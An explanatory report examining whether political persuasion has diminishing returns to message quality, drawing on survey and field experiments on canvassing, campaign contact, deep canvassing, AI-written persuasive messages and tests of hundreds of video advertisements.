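# Does political persuasion have diminishing returns to message quality and personalization?

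## What saturation would mean and how persuasion is measured

Political persuasion is the attempt to change people's political opinions or votes through messages such as television advertisements, leaflets, doorstep conversations and, more recently, text from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Campaigns spend heavily on improving their messages and tailoring them to recipients. How much more persuasive messages can become is disputed. A competent argument may already achieve most of what any argument could, so that further improvement adds little. Alternatively, researchers may have tested only a narrow range of messages so far, and a much better persuader would change opinions or votes much more.

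Suppose an average argument for raising the minimum wage moves readers three points towards agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The best possible argument might move them four points, ten, or thirty. Nobody has that argument to test, so any estimate extrapolates from arguments that people have tried. The extrapolation depends on what the three points measure and on what "better" means.

### Effects and units

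The persuasive effect of a message is a difference between two averages. Researchers assign some people to the message at random, ask everyone the same question, and subtract:

persuasive effect = average answer of people assigned to the message − average answer of people not assigned to it

Because who gets the message is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and the message is the most likely cause of any sizeable difference between them. An average difference of three points could mean that everyone moved three points, or that one person in ten moved thirty and the rest didn't move.

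Much of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which paid respondents see the message as part of a questionnaire. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, recruited 25,982 American adults online and assigned each one of ten policy issues. Most read a message of roughly 150 to 250 words written by a language model, a few read one written by a human, and a fifth read no message. Everyone answered four questions about the policy on a 0 to 100 scale.

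A field experiment takes place in ordinary life. A campaign might send canvassers to a randomly chosen half of the households on a list, and many of those households will not open the door. Comparing only the people who did open it with the other half of the list would be misleading, because people who answer the door differ from people who don't. Researchers therefore usually report the intent-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to the message, averaged over everyone assigned, whether or not it reached them. If canvassers speak to 20% of the people they are assigned and move those people by three points, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.6 points. Dividing 0.6 by 0.2 recovers the three points, provided the visits had no effect on people the canvassers didn't speak to.

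A gain in average agreement can't be read as an equal gain in vote share. If a hundred people all rate a policy at 40 on a 100-point scale and a message moves each of them to 43, average agreement rises by three points, but the share in favour stays at zero because nobody has crossed the midpoint. If instead only three of the hundred move, from 49 to 51, the share in favour rises by three percentage points while average agreement rises by just 0.06. People can also adopt an opinion and then ignore it when they vote. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012) cites work by Gabriel Lenz in which party supporters take up their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they make political choices.

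To compare results across scales, researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have an SD of 30, a three-point effect is 0.1 SD. When a yes-or-no question splits people evenly, the SD is 50 percentage points, so a three-point change in the share saying yes is 0.06 SD.

The scale can also limit how much persuasion a study can measure. If people already average 95 out of 100, no argument can raise the average by more than five points, and the results will look like saturation whatever the quality of the messages. Hackenburg and colleagues guarded against this by choosing issues on which neither Democrats nor Republicans were near either end of the scale.

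### Three claims about the best possible message

Diminishing returns means that each further unit of input adds less effect than the one before. The effect can still grow without limit. On a logarithmic curve, for example, the effect rises by the same amount every time the input multiplies by ten, so going from 10 units to 100 adds as much as going from 1 to 10, though it takes 90 extra units instead of 9.

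Saying that persuasion has a ceiling is a much stronger claim than saying it has diminishing returns. A ceiling means that past some point, even enormous increases in message quality or personalization add almost no persuasive effect.

The messages tested so far differ little in effect, which people also cite as evidence of saturation. But if those messages are all of one kind, such as short essays by competent writers, their similar effects are weak evidence about kinds of messages that nobody has tried.

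The invented numbers below show how hard it can be to tell these apart. A campaign tests three messages that took its writers 1, 10 and 100 hours, and each measured effect has a margin of error of plus or minus half a point.

| Effect in points on a 0–100 agreement scale | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours | 10,000 hours | 1,000,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 | untested | untested |
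| Logarithmic curve | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Ceiling at 5 points | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Small differences so far, then a new kind of message | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

All three accounts fit the campaign's data within the margin of error, but they predict 8, 4.8 and 10 points for the best message that a million hours could produce.

Larger samples are of limited help because the logarithmic curve and the ceiling differ by only 0.3 points at 100 hours. If answers have an SD of 30, shrinking the margin of error to 0.3 points takes about 77,000 people in each group, before any statistical adjustment for what the researchers already know about them. Testing a 10,000-hour message would separate the two curves with far fewer people. No sample of readers of the same three messages, however large, could rule out the new kind of message in the bottom row.

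Diminishing returns are easily confused with a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuasion rises with the logarithm of model size, and they also wrote of an "imminent ceiling". A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so they needed a separate argument for one. They argued that larger models seemed to gain mostly by writing coherently and staying on topic, which the largest models already did without fault.

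### What "better" means

Testing for diminishing returns to message quality requires a measure of quality that is separate from persuasive effect, and the usual definition doesn't readily provide one. People generally use "message quality" to mean whatever makes one message persuade an audience more than another on the same subject and in the same format. If quality is measured only by effect, plotting effect against quality always gives a straight line, so no experiment could reveal diminishing returns.

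Psychologists ran into this problem with the elaboration likelihood model, one of the best-known theories of persuasion. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) uses "elaboration" to mean how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue. When people are both motivated and able to think hard, they take the "central route," and whether they are persuaded depends on the merits of the arguments. People who lack either motivation or ability take the "peripheral route" and rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert or is attractive. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most real cases fall between them.

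Under the model, better arguments should increase persuasion most among people who are paying attention. If persuasion doesn't rise with message quality in a bored audience, the cause may therefore be inattention rather than saturation.

In the experiments behind the model, students read arguments for a "senior comprehensive exam", which they would have to pass to graduate. One strong argument was that, in a cited study, grades rose by 31% at Duke University after it introduced such an exam, and by 8% at comparable universities without one. One weak argument was that the exam would increase students' anxiety. Students with a personal stake found the strong arguments more persuasive than the weak ones, and many later studies using the same material found the same result.

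Petty and Cacioppo had tested their arguments beforehand and counted a message as strong if it produced mainly favourable thoughts in people told to think about it. In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe (1995) objected that this defines quality by its observed effects and leaves open what makes an argument good. If the strong messages had failed to persuade attentive readers, the natural conclusion would have been that they were not strong. In an earlier book, quoted in *Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), O'Keefe compared the finding that strong messages persuade such readers to the discovery that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried."

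Despite this objection, experiments can still test the theory's prediction that the gap between strong and weak arguments narrows when people stop paying attention, because that prediction is not true by definition. O'Keefe also granted that the strong arguments look better by ordinary standards, with more relevant evidence and less self-interested sources. But the theory lacked a standard of quality that did not depend on the audience's reaction.

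In *Normative And Empirical Approach*, two judges assessed 18 of the original arguments using a fixed list of critical questions, such as whether a claimed result might have another explanation. About 25% of the answers counted against the weak arguments and 3% against the strong ones, so Petty and Cacioppo's sorting did reflect a real difference in argument quality.

But an argument can be good in more than one way. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (Areni and Lutz, 1988) distinguished how likely a proposal is to lead to an outcome from how desirable that outcome is, and concluded that earlier experiments had mixed the two. The 2002 study separated them. Sixty students read a case for an oral final exam in which the promised benefits stayed the same but the reasoning was either sound or plainly faulty. In one faulty version, the university had replaced all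 its lectures with tutorials in the same period that grades rose. Faulty reasoning made no detectable difference to attitudes, even among students who expected to take the exam. Only two of the 302 thoughts the students wrote down mentioned the flaws.

With 15 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of half an SD, so the null result on attitudes is weak evidence. The count of thoughts is stronger evidence because it shows that these readers mostly did not notice the difference in quality, and a difference readers don't notice is unlikely to change their attitudes much. An expert may therefore judge one argument to be much better than another when the two are equally persuasive.

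Researchers studying returns to quality need inputs they can measure before seeing any effect. Experts can rate messages in advance. With language models, researchers can vary the model's size (the number of adjustable values inside it) or its post-training (further training, after the model has learned from text, that shapes its behavior). They can also count the checkable factual claims a persuader makes in one conversation, called information density. Hackenburg and colleagues added a "task completion" score, with one point each for legible prose, staying on topic and arguing the intended side.

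Each of these captures one ingredient of quality, and returns may level off for one while improving another still increases persuasion. A measure can also reach its maximum even though a better message would be more persuasive. The task completion score stops at three, so a brilliant message scores the same as an adequate one.

### Receiving, accepting and adding up

Even a good message can't persuade people who never read it. Models of public opinion have long treated opinion change as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended this approach to citizens who face two opposing streams of messages, and his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* incorporated it into the receive-accept-sample model. People receive a message when they are exposed to it and understand it, and they accept it when they let it count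 toward their opinion. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also know enough to see when a message conflicts with their existing values, so they resist more of what they receive.

The two tendencies have opposite effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that inattentive citizens receive 10% of messages and accept 60% of those, moderately attentive citizens receive 50% and accept 40%, and the most attentive receive 90% and accept 10%. The three groups then accept 6%, 20% and 9% of all the messages sent. In this example, inattentive citizens would be the easiest to persuade in a laboratory, where everyone receives the message, but a campaign would have the most effect on moderately attentive ones.

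Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested Zaller's model on Canada's 1988 election, in which the main issue was a free trade agreement with the United States. They used interviews with 3,609 voters over the campaign and counted voters as having received the parties' messages if they could say where each party stood on ties with the United States. Of the most politically aware third of voters, 65% could do so, compared with 30% of the least aware third. Contrary to the model, among voters who had received the messages, greater awareness did not tie opinions on free trade more closely to prior leanings. One election cannot settle the matter, but the distinction between receiving and accepting messages is better supported than Zaller's account of who resists them.

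"Sample" refers to how people answer survey questions. The handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* explains that they average over whatever considerations come to mind at that moment, and that recent ones come to mind most easily. In the chapter *Basic processes of "attitude change"* in Zaller (1992), a change of attitude is a lasting shift in the balance of considerations for and against. People who fill in a questionnaire straight after a message may answer with its points fresh in their minds, and some of the effect will fade as those points become harder to recall.

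Reach, effect and persistence combine by multiplication:

total influence = share of people reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts

If a message reaches 20% of voters, moves them three points, and a third of that effect lasts until election day, average opinion among all voters moves by 0.2 points. Doubling either the message's persuasiveness or its reach would raise this to 0.4 points. Reaching every voter would multiply the original total by five. Full persistence would multiply it by three, and persistence could add more only if effects grow with time. The only arithmetic limit on the effect among those reached is the end of the opinion scale. The question about saturation is whether that effect has some other limit.

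In a survey experiment, nearly everyone receives the message and researchers usually ask their questions right afterward, so the result estimates the effect on people who were reached. An intent-to-treat effect from a field experiment also depends on how many people the message reached and, if researchers wait before asking, on how long its effect lasted. A field effect far below a survey effect therefore doesn't prove that the message was weak.

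The three factors are not independent. An hour-long conversation may persuade the people who finish it, but most people who start it may quit before the end. And if Petty and Cacioppo are right that attitude changes through the central route last longer, improving an argument could keep increasing persistence after the immediate effect has stopped rising.

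## What field experiments on canvassing and campaign contact find

The best-known evidence that political persuasion has little room left to improve comes from American election campaigns that let researchers randomly choose whom to contact. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, gathered 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, television and online advertisements, though a few used natural comparisons instead of randomization. Their best estimate was that campaign contact had zero effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections.

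Kalla and Broockman expressed effects in percentage points of vote share for the campaign's candidate. Where they could, they converted intent-to-treat effects into effects on the people the campaign reached, which can greatly magnify noise. For a study of canvassing in two Pennsylvania legislative districts, they had to assume a contact rate of 20%. This turned a six-point loss among everyone assigned to be canvassed into a thirty-point loss among those contacted, with a margin of error of thirty points.

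Their averages differ by type of contest and by timing. The 95% interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Contest and timing | Average effect (pp of vote share) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, contact earlier, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, contact earlier, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
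| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

In the last two months of a general election, campaign contact persuades about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman's most optimistic estimate is one in 175.

The estimate in the first row looks more precise than it should because it relies heavily on one study. Weighting each study by its precision reproduces the published average, and a single direct-mail study from 2004 gets about 70% of the weight. Without that study, the average would be about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. That average is still small, but the interval includes an effect of one point, which could decide a close election.

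Kalla and Broockman describe the positive effects in both primaries and ballot measures as clear, but only the confidence interval for ballot measures excludes zero. The primary average combines seven estimates that range from 0.4 points for recorded phone calls to 42 points for in-person visits by the candidate. The interval for early contact excludes zero only if one leaves out a study that tested seven kinds of advertising at once, which raises the average to 3.2 points.

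### Nine studies with Working America

Few of the 40 experiments provided much evidence about conversation. The eight that tested personal contact close to a general election gave a combined estimate of minus two points with a standard error of 1.7, so the true effect could have been a modest gain or a sizeable loss. Yet one would expect conversation to have the largest effects, since it raises turnout more than other kinds of contact do. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national organization that sends canvassers door to door.

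Seven of the nine were randomized. Working America first invited voters by mail to take online surveys with dozens of questions on many subjects, so that respondents were unlikely to connect the surveys with a later visit. Canvassers then called on the people who had answered. They opened every conversation the same way and moved on to either the persuasive script or a placebo script only once they had the right person at the door. Follow-up surveys compared the persuasion and placebo groups, both of which included only people who had answered the door.

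The persuasive script was competent. Canvassers asked which issue mattered most to the voter and whom the voter currently supported. They explained that Working America did not belong to any party, then described the candidates' records on the issue the voter had named, so the message was already personalized in a simple way.

The four randomized experiments in the final stretch of the 2016 campaign found a pooled effect of −0.005 SD, or about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction, with a margin of error of two points. When these were combined with earlier studies of personal contact, the average effect was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

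Bad canvassing is unlikely to explain why visits late in a general election hardly changed whom people voted for. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week after the visits. In North Carolina in 2016, it raised turnout by nearly two points, an effect 43% larger than earlier research on canvassing would predict.

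### Early contact and unusual candidates

Kalla and Broockman found two circumstances in which general-election campaigns seemed to persuade voters. One was when campaigns contacted voters long before the election and the effects were measured immediately. In late August 2016, Working America's canvassing raised support for Ohio's Democratic Senate candidate by 5.9 points. By election day, the effect on those voters had disappeared. When the same canvassing programme continued into the last weeks of the campaign, it no longer had even an immediate effect.

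The fading concerns how long effects last and doesn't explain why the late visits failed. The same organization used the same script for the early and late visits, so the effect disappeared because of something about the voters or their surroundings. Studies of campaign mail and of television advertisements for the Texas governor Rick Perry suggest a similar pattern, though in both cases the early and late estimates are too imprecise to tell apart.

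The other circumstance arose when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and a campaign spent heavily to find the voters who might object. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position. Many didn't know that the Republican senator did not consistently share it. The group wrote only to these voters and gained 3.9 points among them. Few campaigns could copy this, because most voters don't answer surveys.

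In North Carolina, Working America's canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to move towards the Democrat and white voters away from him. The organization learned this only from its experiment, and then dropped many white voters from its lists. It also used experiments to redirect its canvassing in Ohio, where the later visits gained an estimated 2.75 points in the presidential race. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, a brief for campaigners by Kalla and Broockman, estimates that such targeting in one state gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition.

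Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that all these late successes could be flukes, since a few of the many estimates would look significant by chance. The later work in North Carolina and Ohio was also not randomized. If the successes are real, they came mostly from choosing the right voters and having damaging information to tell them.

### Why zero need not mean saturated

Experiments would find an average effect of zero if no message could move voters any further. They would also find zero in several other situations, including some where a better message could still move voters substantially.

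Cancellation between opposing campaigns does not explain the experimental results, though it might explain why heavily contested elections can end up where they would have anyway. An opponent can't aim its reply only at the households a researcher picked at random. If an extra message worked, the people assigned to it would therefore still end up more favourable to the campaign than the control group, even with the other side advertising to both groups.

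People missing the message can't explain the canvassing results either, because those comparisons include only people who talked to a canvasser. It could explain part of the result for mail, because nobody records who reads a leaflet, so the estimates include people who threw it away.

Voters may also have had so many campaign messages that one more makes no difference. Kalla and Broockman call this the "saturation" explanation and argue against it for canvassing because few voters had received any other visit. In their election-day survey, 24% of the people whom Working America had not canvassed recalled in-person contact from a campaign, while 92% recalled television advertisements. But only 38% of the people whom Working America had canvassed recalled any in-person contact, so the 24% probably understates how common visits were. Even voters who have had no other visit may hear from the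 canvasser what television has been broadcasting for weeks.

Another possible explanation is party labels, which appear on general-election ballots and decide the vote for most people. Persuasion appears to work better in primaries and ballot measures, which lack this cue. But voters usually know less about primary candidates and ballot measures too, so the comparison can't separate loyalty from knowledge. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports a survey experiment that did separate them for policy opinions, using 24 issues and 48 messages. Arguments moved Americans just as much when Donald Trump or Joe Biden, as leader of their own party, took the opposite side. But real campaigns are more hostile than most surveys, and in *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, partisans accepted unwelcome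 evidence less readily when the experimenters made them feel adversarial.

Finally, campaigns may have been using the wrong messages. Kalla and Broockman leave this possibility open, and Kalla supported it with a parallel from turnout research in an interview with Grossmann (2022), *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*. A 1998 experiment in New Haven found that mail had essentially no effect on whether people voted. Researchers later wrote letters that applied social pressure, and mail became a cheap and effective way to raise turnout, so the New Haven result was not the limit of what mail could do.

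### What voters already know

The explanation that Kalla and Broockman themselves favoured in 2018 combined party labels with information. By election day, they argued, voters have heard nearly everything a campaign could tell them and have kept what they care to keep. A simple model shows how this would limit persuasion. Suppose a voter's rating of a candidate is the average of everything the voter knows about that candidate, with each fact counting equally:

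change in rating = (rating the new fact would justify by itself − current rating) ÷ (number of facts already known + 1)

If a voter knows nine facts about a candidate and rates the candidate 40 out of 100, a new fact that would by itself justify an 80 raises the rating by 4 points. The same fact adds only 0.4 points for a voter who also starts at 40 but knows 99 facts. A fact that confirms the current rating moves neither voter, however well the campaign presents it.

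In this model, persuasion has diminishing returns to information, but a more informative message would still persuade voters more than a less informative one. Five such facts at once would move the well-informed voter by about 1.9 points, compared with 0.4 for one fact.

In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, Broockman and Kalla (2023) tested whether voters' prior knowledge or their party loyalty better explains small effects. They ran four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential election, with 113,742 people and 291 messages. Trump had dominated the news for four years, while many voters knew much less about Biden. If prior knowledge were the main obstacle, messages about Biden should have larger effects than messages about Trump, whereas party loyalty would keep both effects small.

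Kalla told Grossmann that messages about Biden, both for and against him, moved the vote margin by about four points on average, while messages about Trump moved it by about one and a half. The margin is one candidate's share minus the other's, so four points of margin correspond to about two points of vote share. Republicans who read praise of Biden moved towards him, and strong Republicans moved about as much as weak ones. This is evidence against the idea that partisans ignore messages that don't suit their side.

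People who read about Trump's failings in a particular area rated him lower in that area, but their overall opinion of him barely changed. They seem to have believed the message but given it little weight against years of news about him.

Specific messages also persuaded more than vague ones. Many of the vague ones came from real campaigns, so those campaigns could have written more persuasive messages, at least about Biden.

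Biden and Trump differ in more than how much voters knew about them, so one pair of candidates can't establish the rule. In *What's better than calling Trump weird?*, Broockman and Kalla partly repeated the comparison with the 2024 candidates. As advisers to Democratic consultants, they tested 76 video advertisements on more than 100,000 people that August. Advertisements praising Kamala Harris, whom voters knew less well, won her votes, and advertisements attacking Trump did not. But none of the advertisements attacked Harris or praised Trump, so the result could mean that praise works better than attacks. The 2020 experiments are a better test because they included both praise and attacks for each candidate.

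These were also surveys that asked people, moments after they read a message, how they would vote. Kalla warned against taking the size of the effects literally and put more trust in the difference between the candidates. In *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, Nickerson and Rogers (2020) similarly objected that campaign experiments in general isolate one message from the noise of a real election.

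On this evidence, late campaigning has near-zero effects in large part because voters have already heard so much. This is a kind of saturation, but it is limited to a particular subject and time, so a voter who can't learn anything useful about Trump may still change sides after hearing about an unfamiliar candidate.

### Deep canvassing

In their 2018 review, Kalla and Broockman pointed to some cases of faster opinion change, including their 2016 experiment on deep canvassing. In this method, canvassers hold long, non-judgmental conversations and exchange personal stories with voters instead of reciting a candidate's record. The canvassers visited homes in South Florida to discuss prejudice against transgender people. They invited voters to recall a time when others judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same.

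About 68,000 registered voters received an invitation to an initial survey, and 1,825 completed it. Canvassers reached 501 of those, or 27%, and talked with some about transgender people and with others about recycling. The conversations about transgender people took around ten minutes and raised warmth towards them by about 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, an effect that lasted at least three months. They also increased support for a law against discrimination.

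Three later field experiments extended the method to attitudes towards unauthorized immigrants as well as transgender people. Canvassers from seven community organizations spoke with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. In the experiment on immigration, some voters heard only arguments, while others heard the same arguments and also exchanged stories with the canvassers. The arguments alone had no detectable effect, but the full conversation shifted attitudes by 0.08 SD for at least four months.

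An effect of 0.08 SD is much smaller than the one in South Florida, where ten points would be a third of an SD if warmth ratings had an SD of 30. Differences in the survey questions may explain part of the gap, but first estimates from small experiments also tend to shrink when researchers repeat the experiments. On a yes-or-no question that splits voters evenly, 0.08 SD is four percentage points. If canvassers reached only 27% of the people on their list, as in South Florida, the average gain across the whole list would be about one percentage point.

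Experiments on deep canvassing show that face-to-face persuasion can work and last, and that one kind of conversation can succeed where another fails. These findings don't directly contradict the estimate of zero persuasive effect in general elections, because the experiments measured attitudes towards groups of people and related policies, not votes between two candidates with party labels. Most respondents had also probably heard far less campaigning on these subjects than on a presidential race.

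People's Action (2020), a progressive advocacy group, tried to influence vote choice through 695 deep canvassing conversations by phone in July 2020. Broockman and Kalla evaluated the results. Biden's margin rose by 3.1 points, or about 1.5 points of vote share, in surveys taken an average of six days later. The group estimated that its calls were 102 times more effective per person than the average presidential persuasion programme.

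That comparison makes the method look better than it should. The calls took place more than three months before the election, when ordinary campaign contact also tends to have an effect if researchers measure it quickly, averaging about two points of vote share in Kalla and Broockman's review. The evaluation also didn't randomly assign people to receive calls. It compared opinion changes among people the callers reached with changes among others who took the same surveys, and the opinions of people who stay on the line for a long political call may already have been changing differently.

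### Listening and storytelling

A deep canvasser tells a story, asks for one in return, and listens without passing judgement. Many practitioners thought the listening was essential because it might lower people's defences and make them think harder about the subject. The earlier experiments could not test this because they combined listening with storytelling.

Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, in *Listen for a change?*, separated the effects of storytelling and listening. They recruited 1,485 Americans for ten-minute video conversations about unauthorized immigration with trained canvassers. They randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser practised high-quality listening, so participants got both, one or neither. If listening makes a story more persuasive, the story should have a larger effect among people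 who also had an attentive listener.

The story reduced prejudice and increased support for more welcoming policies, and the change persisted at a later follow-up, but listening added no detectable persuasion. Attentive listening did make people less defensive and improve their opinion of the canvasser. *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, from Hebrew University of Jerusalem, concludes that what persuaders say may matter more than how empathetically they say it.

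If the four groups were about equal in size, each had some 370 people. That is enough to make a large added effect from listening unlikely, but not to rule out a small one, and the whole deep canvassing conversation had moved attitudes by only 0.08 SD in the earlier trial on immigration. Arguments alone failed in that trial, so the two results together suggest that the canvasser's story produces most of the effect. Other kinds of content can also persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) traced AI's advantage over expert human persuaders in text conversations on policy issues to the larger amount of information the AI supplied.

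Persuaders can therefore improve part of a conversation, and even make the whole conversation more pleasant, without changing more minds. Listening might still increase a campaign's total influence by keeping people at the door who would otherwise have closed it. An experiment on people who had already signed up for a ten-minute conversation could not measure that benefit.

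## How much better the best advertisements are than average ones

Estimating how much a campaign would gain by finding a better message requires testing many messages in the same way. Most canvassing experiments can't show this because they test only one or two scripts. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 survey experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 video advertisements on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020.

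The campaigns had hired Swayable, a company that tests advertisements before they air. Respondents watched either one of the advertisements or a public service video on a topic such as texting while driving. They then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and Hewitt and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed every experiment that met their criteria, whatever its result, so campaigns could not hide their failures or their best tactics.

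| Contests | Average effect (points on the 0–100 scale) | SD of true effects | 95% interval for that SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 downballot | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.9 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

Downballot contests are those below the presidency, such as races for the Senate or governor. The SD here describes how much the advertisements' effects vary. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the 2018 figure in the article's text from 1.5 to 1.4.

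If the effects follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the 2020 presidential advertisements moved people by between 0.5 and 1.1 points. Hewitt and colleagues put the standard deviation at 51% of the average effect across their data, so advertisements 50% more effective than average are common. But in the 2020 presidential race, where the average effect was 0.8 points, such an advertisement would move people only 0.4 points more on a 100-point scale. When Hewitt and colleagues counted each respondent as simply for or against a candidate, the average effects were a little larger, ranging from 1.1 percentage points of vote share in the presidential race to 2.6 in 2018.

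The 2018 average is less trustworthy than the others. Respondents that year could skip the question about voting or answer "no opinion", and people who watched the public service video did so more often, probably because they had never heard of the candidates. This could distort the average effect, but it should matter much less for differences between advertisements in the same experiment, because people skipped the question at similar rates whichever advertisement they saw.

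### Separating real differences from noise

Two equally good advertisements will almost never get the same result in a test, because different people happen to watch each one. Measured effects therefore vary more than true effects do:

variance of measured effects = variance of true effects + variance from sampling noise

The variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD). Researchers can calculate the variance due to random error from the number of people in each test and how much their answers differ, then subtract it from the variance of the measured effects to get the true variance. In an invented example, the measured effects of many advertisements have an SD of 0.95 points, and each measurement has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.9 points. The variance of the measured effects is about 0.90, of which 0.81, or about 90%, comes from random error. The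 remaining 0.09 is the true variance, which is an SD of 0.3 points.

The real calculation also gives more weight to precise tests. It accounts for the comparison group shared by all the advertisements in one experiment, since an unusual group raises or lowers all their measured effects together.

Hewitt and colleagues checked the method in their *Online Appendix* (2024) by simulating 500 collections of 100 trials in which every true effect was identical. Their test wrongly detected differences in 6% of the collections, close to the expected 5%. When they applied the same test to the actual data on vote choice, they found clear differences among advertisements in both 2018 and the 2020 presidential race. The result for the 2020 downballot races fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

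### What a longer search would find

These averages and SDs make it possible to estimate what a campaign would gain by producing more advertisements and keeping the best. Assume that true effects follow a bell curve and that testing always identifies the best advertisement. Then

expected effect of the best advertisement = average effect + k × SD of true effects

where k depends only on how many advertisements the campaign tries. It is 1.54 for 10 advertisements, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

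| Expected effect of the best advertisement (points on the 0–100 scale) | 1 tried | 10 tried | 100 tried | 1,000 tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 downballot | 2.3 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

In the presidential race, the first nine extra advertisements add about half a point, the next 90 add 0.3 and the next 900 add 0.2. Returns to searching diminish quickly because exceptional advertisements are rare and each one is harder to find than the last. This happens even though the calculation sets no limit on how much voters could be persuaded.

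The election an advertisement runs in matters more than picking the best from many advertisements. An average advertisement from 2018 had a larger effect than the expected best of 1,000 in the 2020 presidential race. To match it, a presidential campaign would need an advertisement five SDs above the average, and on a bell curve only about one in 3.5 million is that good. Many of the 2018 candidates were little known, so this fits Broockman and Kalla's evidence that messages have larger effects when voters know less about a candidate.

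The least realistic assumption is that testing is perfect. With the hypothetical standard error of 0.9 points used above, the highest-scoring of ten presidential advertisements would show an effect of about 2.3 points in the test, but its expected true effect would be only 0.9 points, barely better than average. Testing nine times as many people would cut the standard error to 0.3 points and raise the winner's expected true effect to 1.1 points.

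The SDs are also uncertain. Across the 95% interval for the presidential SD, the expected best of 100 advertisements ranges from 1.2 to 2.1 points. In 2018, part of the SD came from differences between experiments. Within a single experiment, the SD was closer to 1.3, which would lower the expected best of 100 from 5.8 to about 5.5 points.

The bell curve is a guess at the extremes, because 617 advertisements from three sets of elections contain little information about the best one in a thousand. If a few advertisements are far better than a bell curve would predict, a long search would improve results more than the table shows.

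Campaigns also don't draw advertisements at random. Ten advertisements from one team will probably resemble one another, which reduces the gain from testing them all, but the team can learn from each test and improve its next attempt. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* recommends repeated testing and refinement for this reason, and describes the top tenth of advertisements as persuasive on any subject. Swayable sells these tests and gives no figures for the gain. Because of random error, the top tenth by measured effect would look persuasive even if every advertisement were equally good.

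Finally, the advertisement that does best in a test has to remain better than average afterward. Hewitt and colleagues examined three sets of policy advertisements that researchers had retested at least six months after the first test. In two of the three sets, the original winner again beat the average advertisement. This is encouraging for campaigns, but the estimates were imprecise and the advertisements were about issues such as universal basic income.

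### Predicting which advertisement will work

Campaigns wouldn't have to search for the best advertisements if they knew what makes one persuasive. According to many theories, persuasiveness depends on matching the message and messenger to the audience at the right time. If so, advertisements could have large effects in favourable circumstances even if their average effect is small.

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) looked for circumstances in which political advertisements have larger effects. They ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign, from the March primaries until election day. Respondents watched either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point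 scale and vote intention by 0.7 percentage points. The vote estimate has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the true effect could be zero.

Coppock and colleagues compared attacks with praise, candidates' advertisements with those of outside groups, and early advertisements with late ones. They also compared battleground states with the rest of the country, and Democrats, Republicans and independents with one another. They found no type of advertisement that had large effects and no group of voters that responded strongly. Democrats came closest to being an exception, because they responded more to advertisements for their own side than to those for the other, but Republicans showed no such pattern.

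The evidence on opinions of the candidates is better than the evidence on votes. Attack ads moved vote intention by an estimated 2.8 points more than ads that praised a candidate, with a standard error of 1.6. Effects on vote intention were also 1.7 points smaller in battleground states, with a standard error of 1.0. Chance could explain either gap, but both are larger than the average effect, so the experiments could have missed differences that a campaign would care about.

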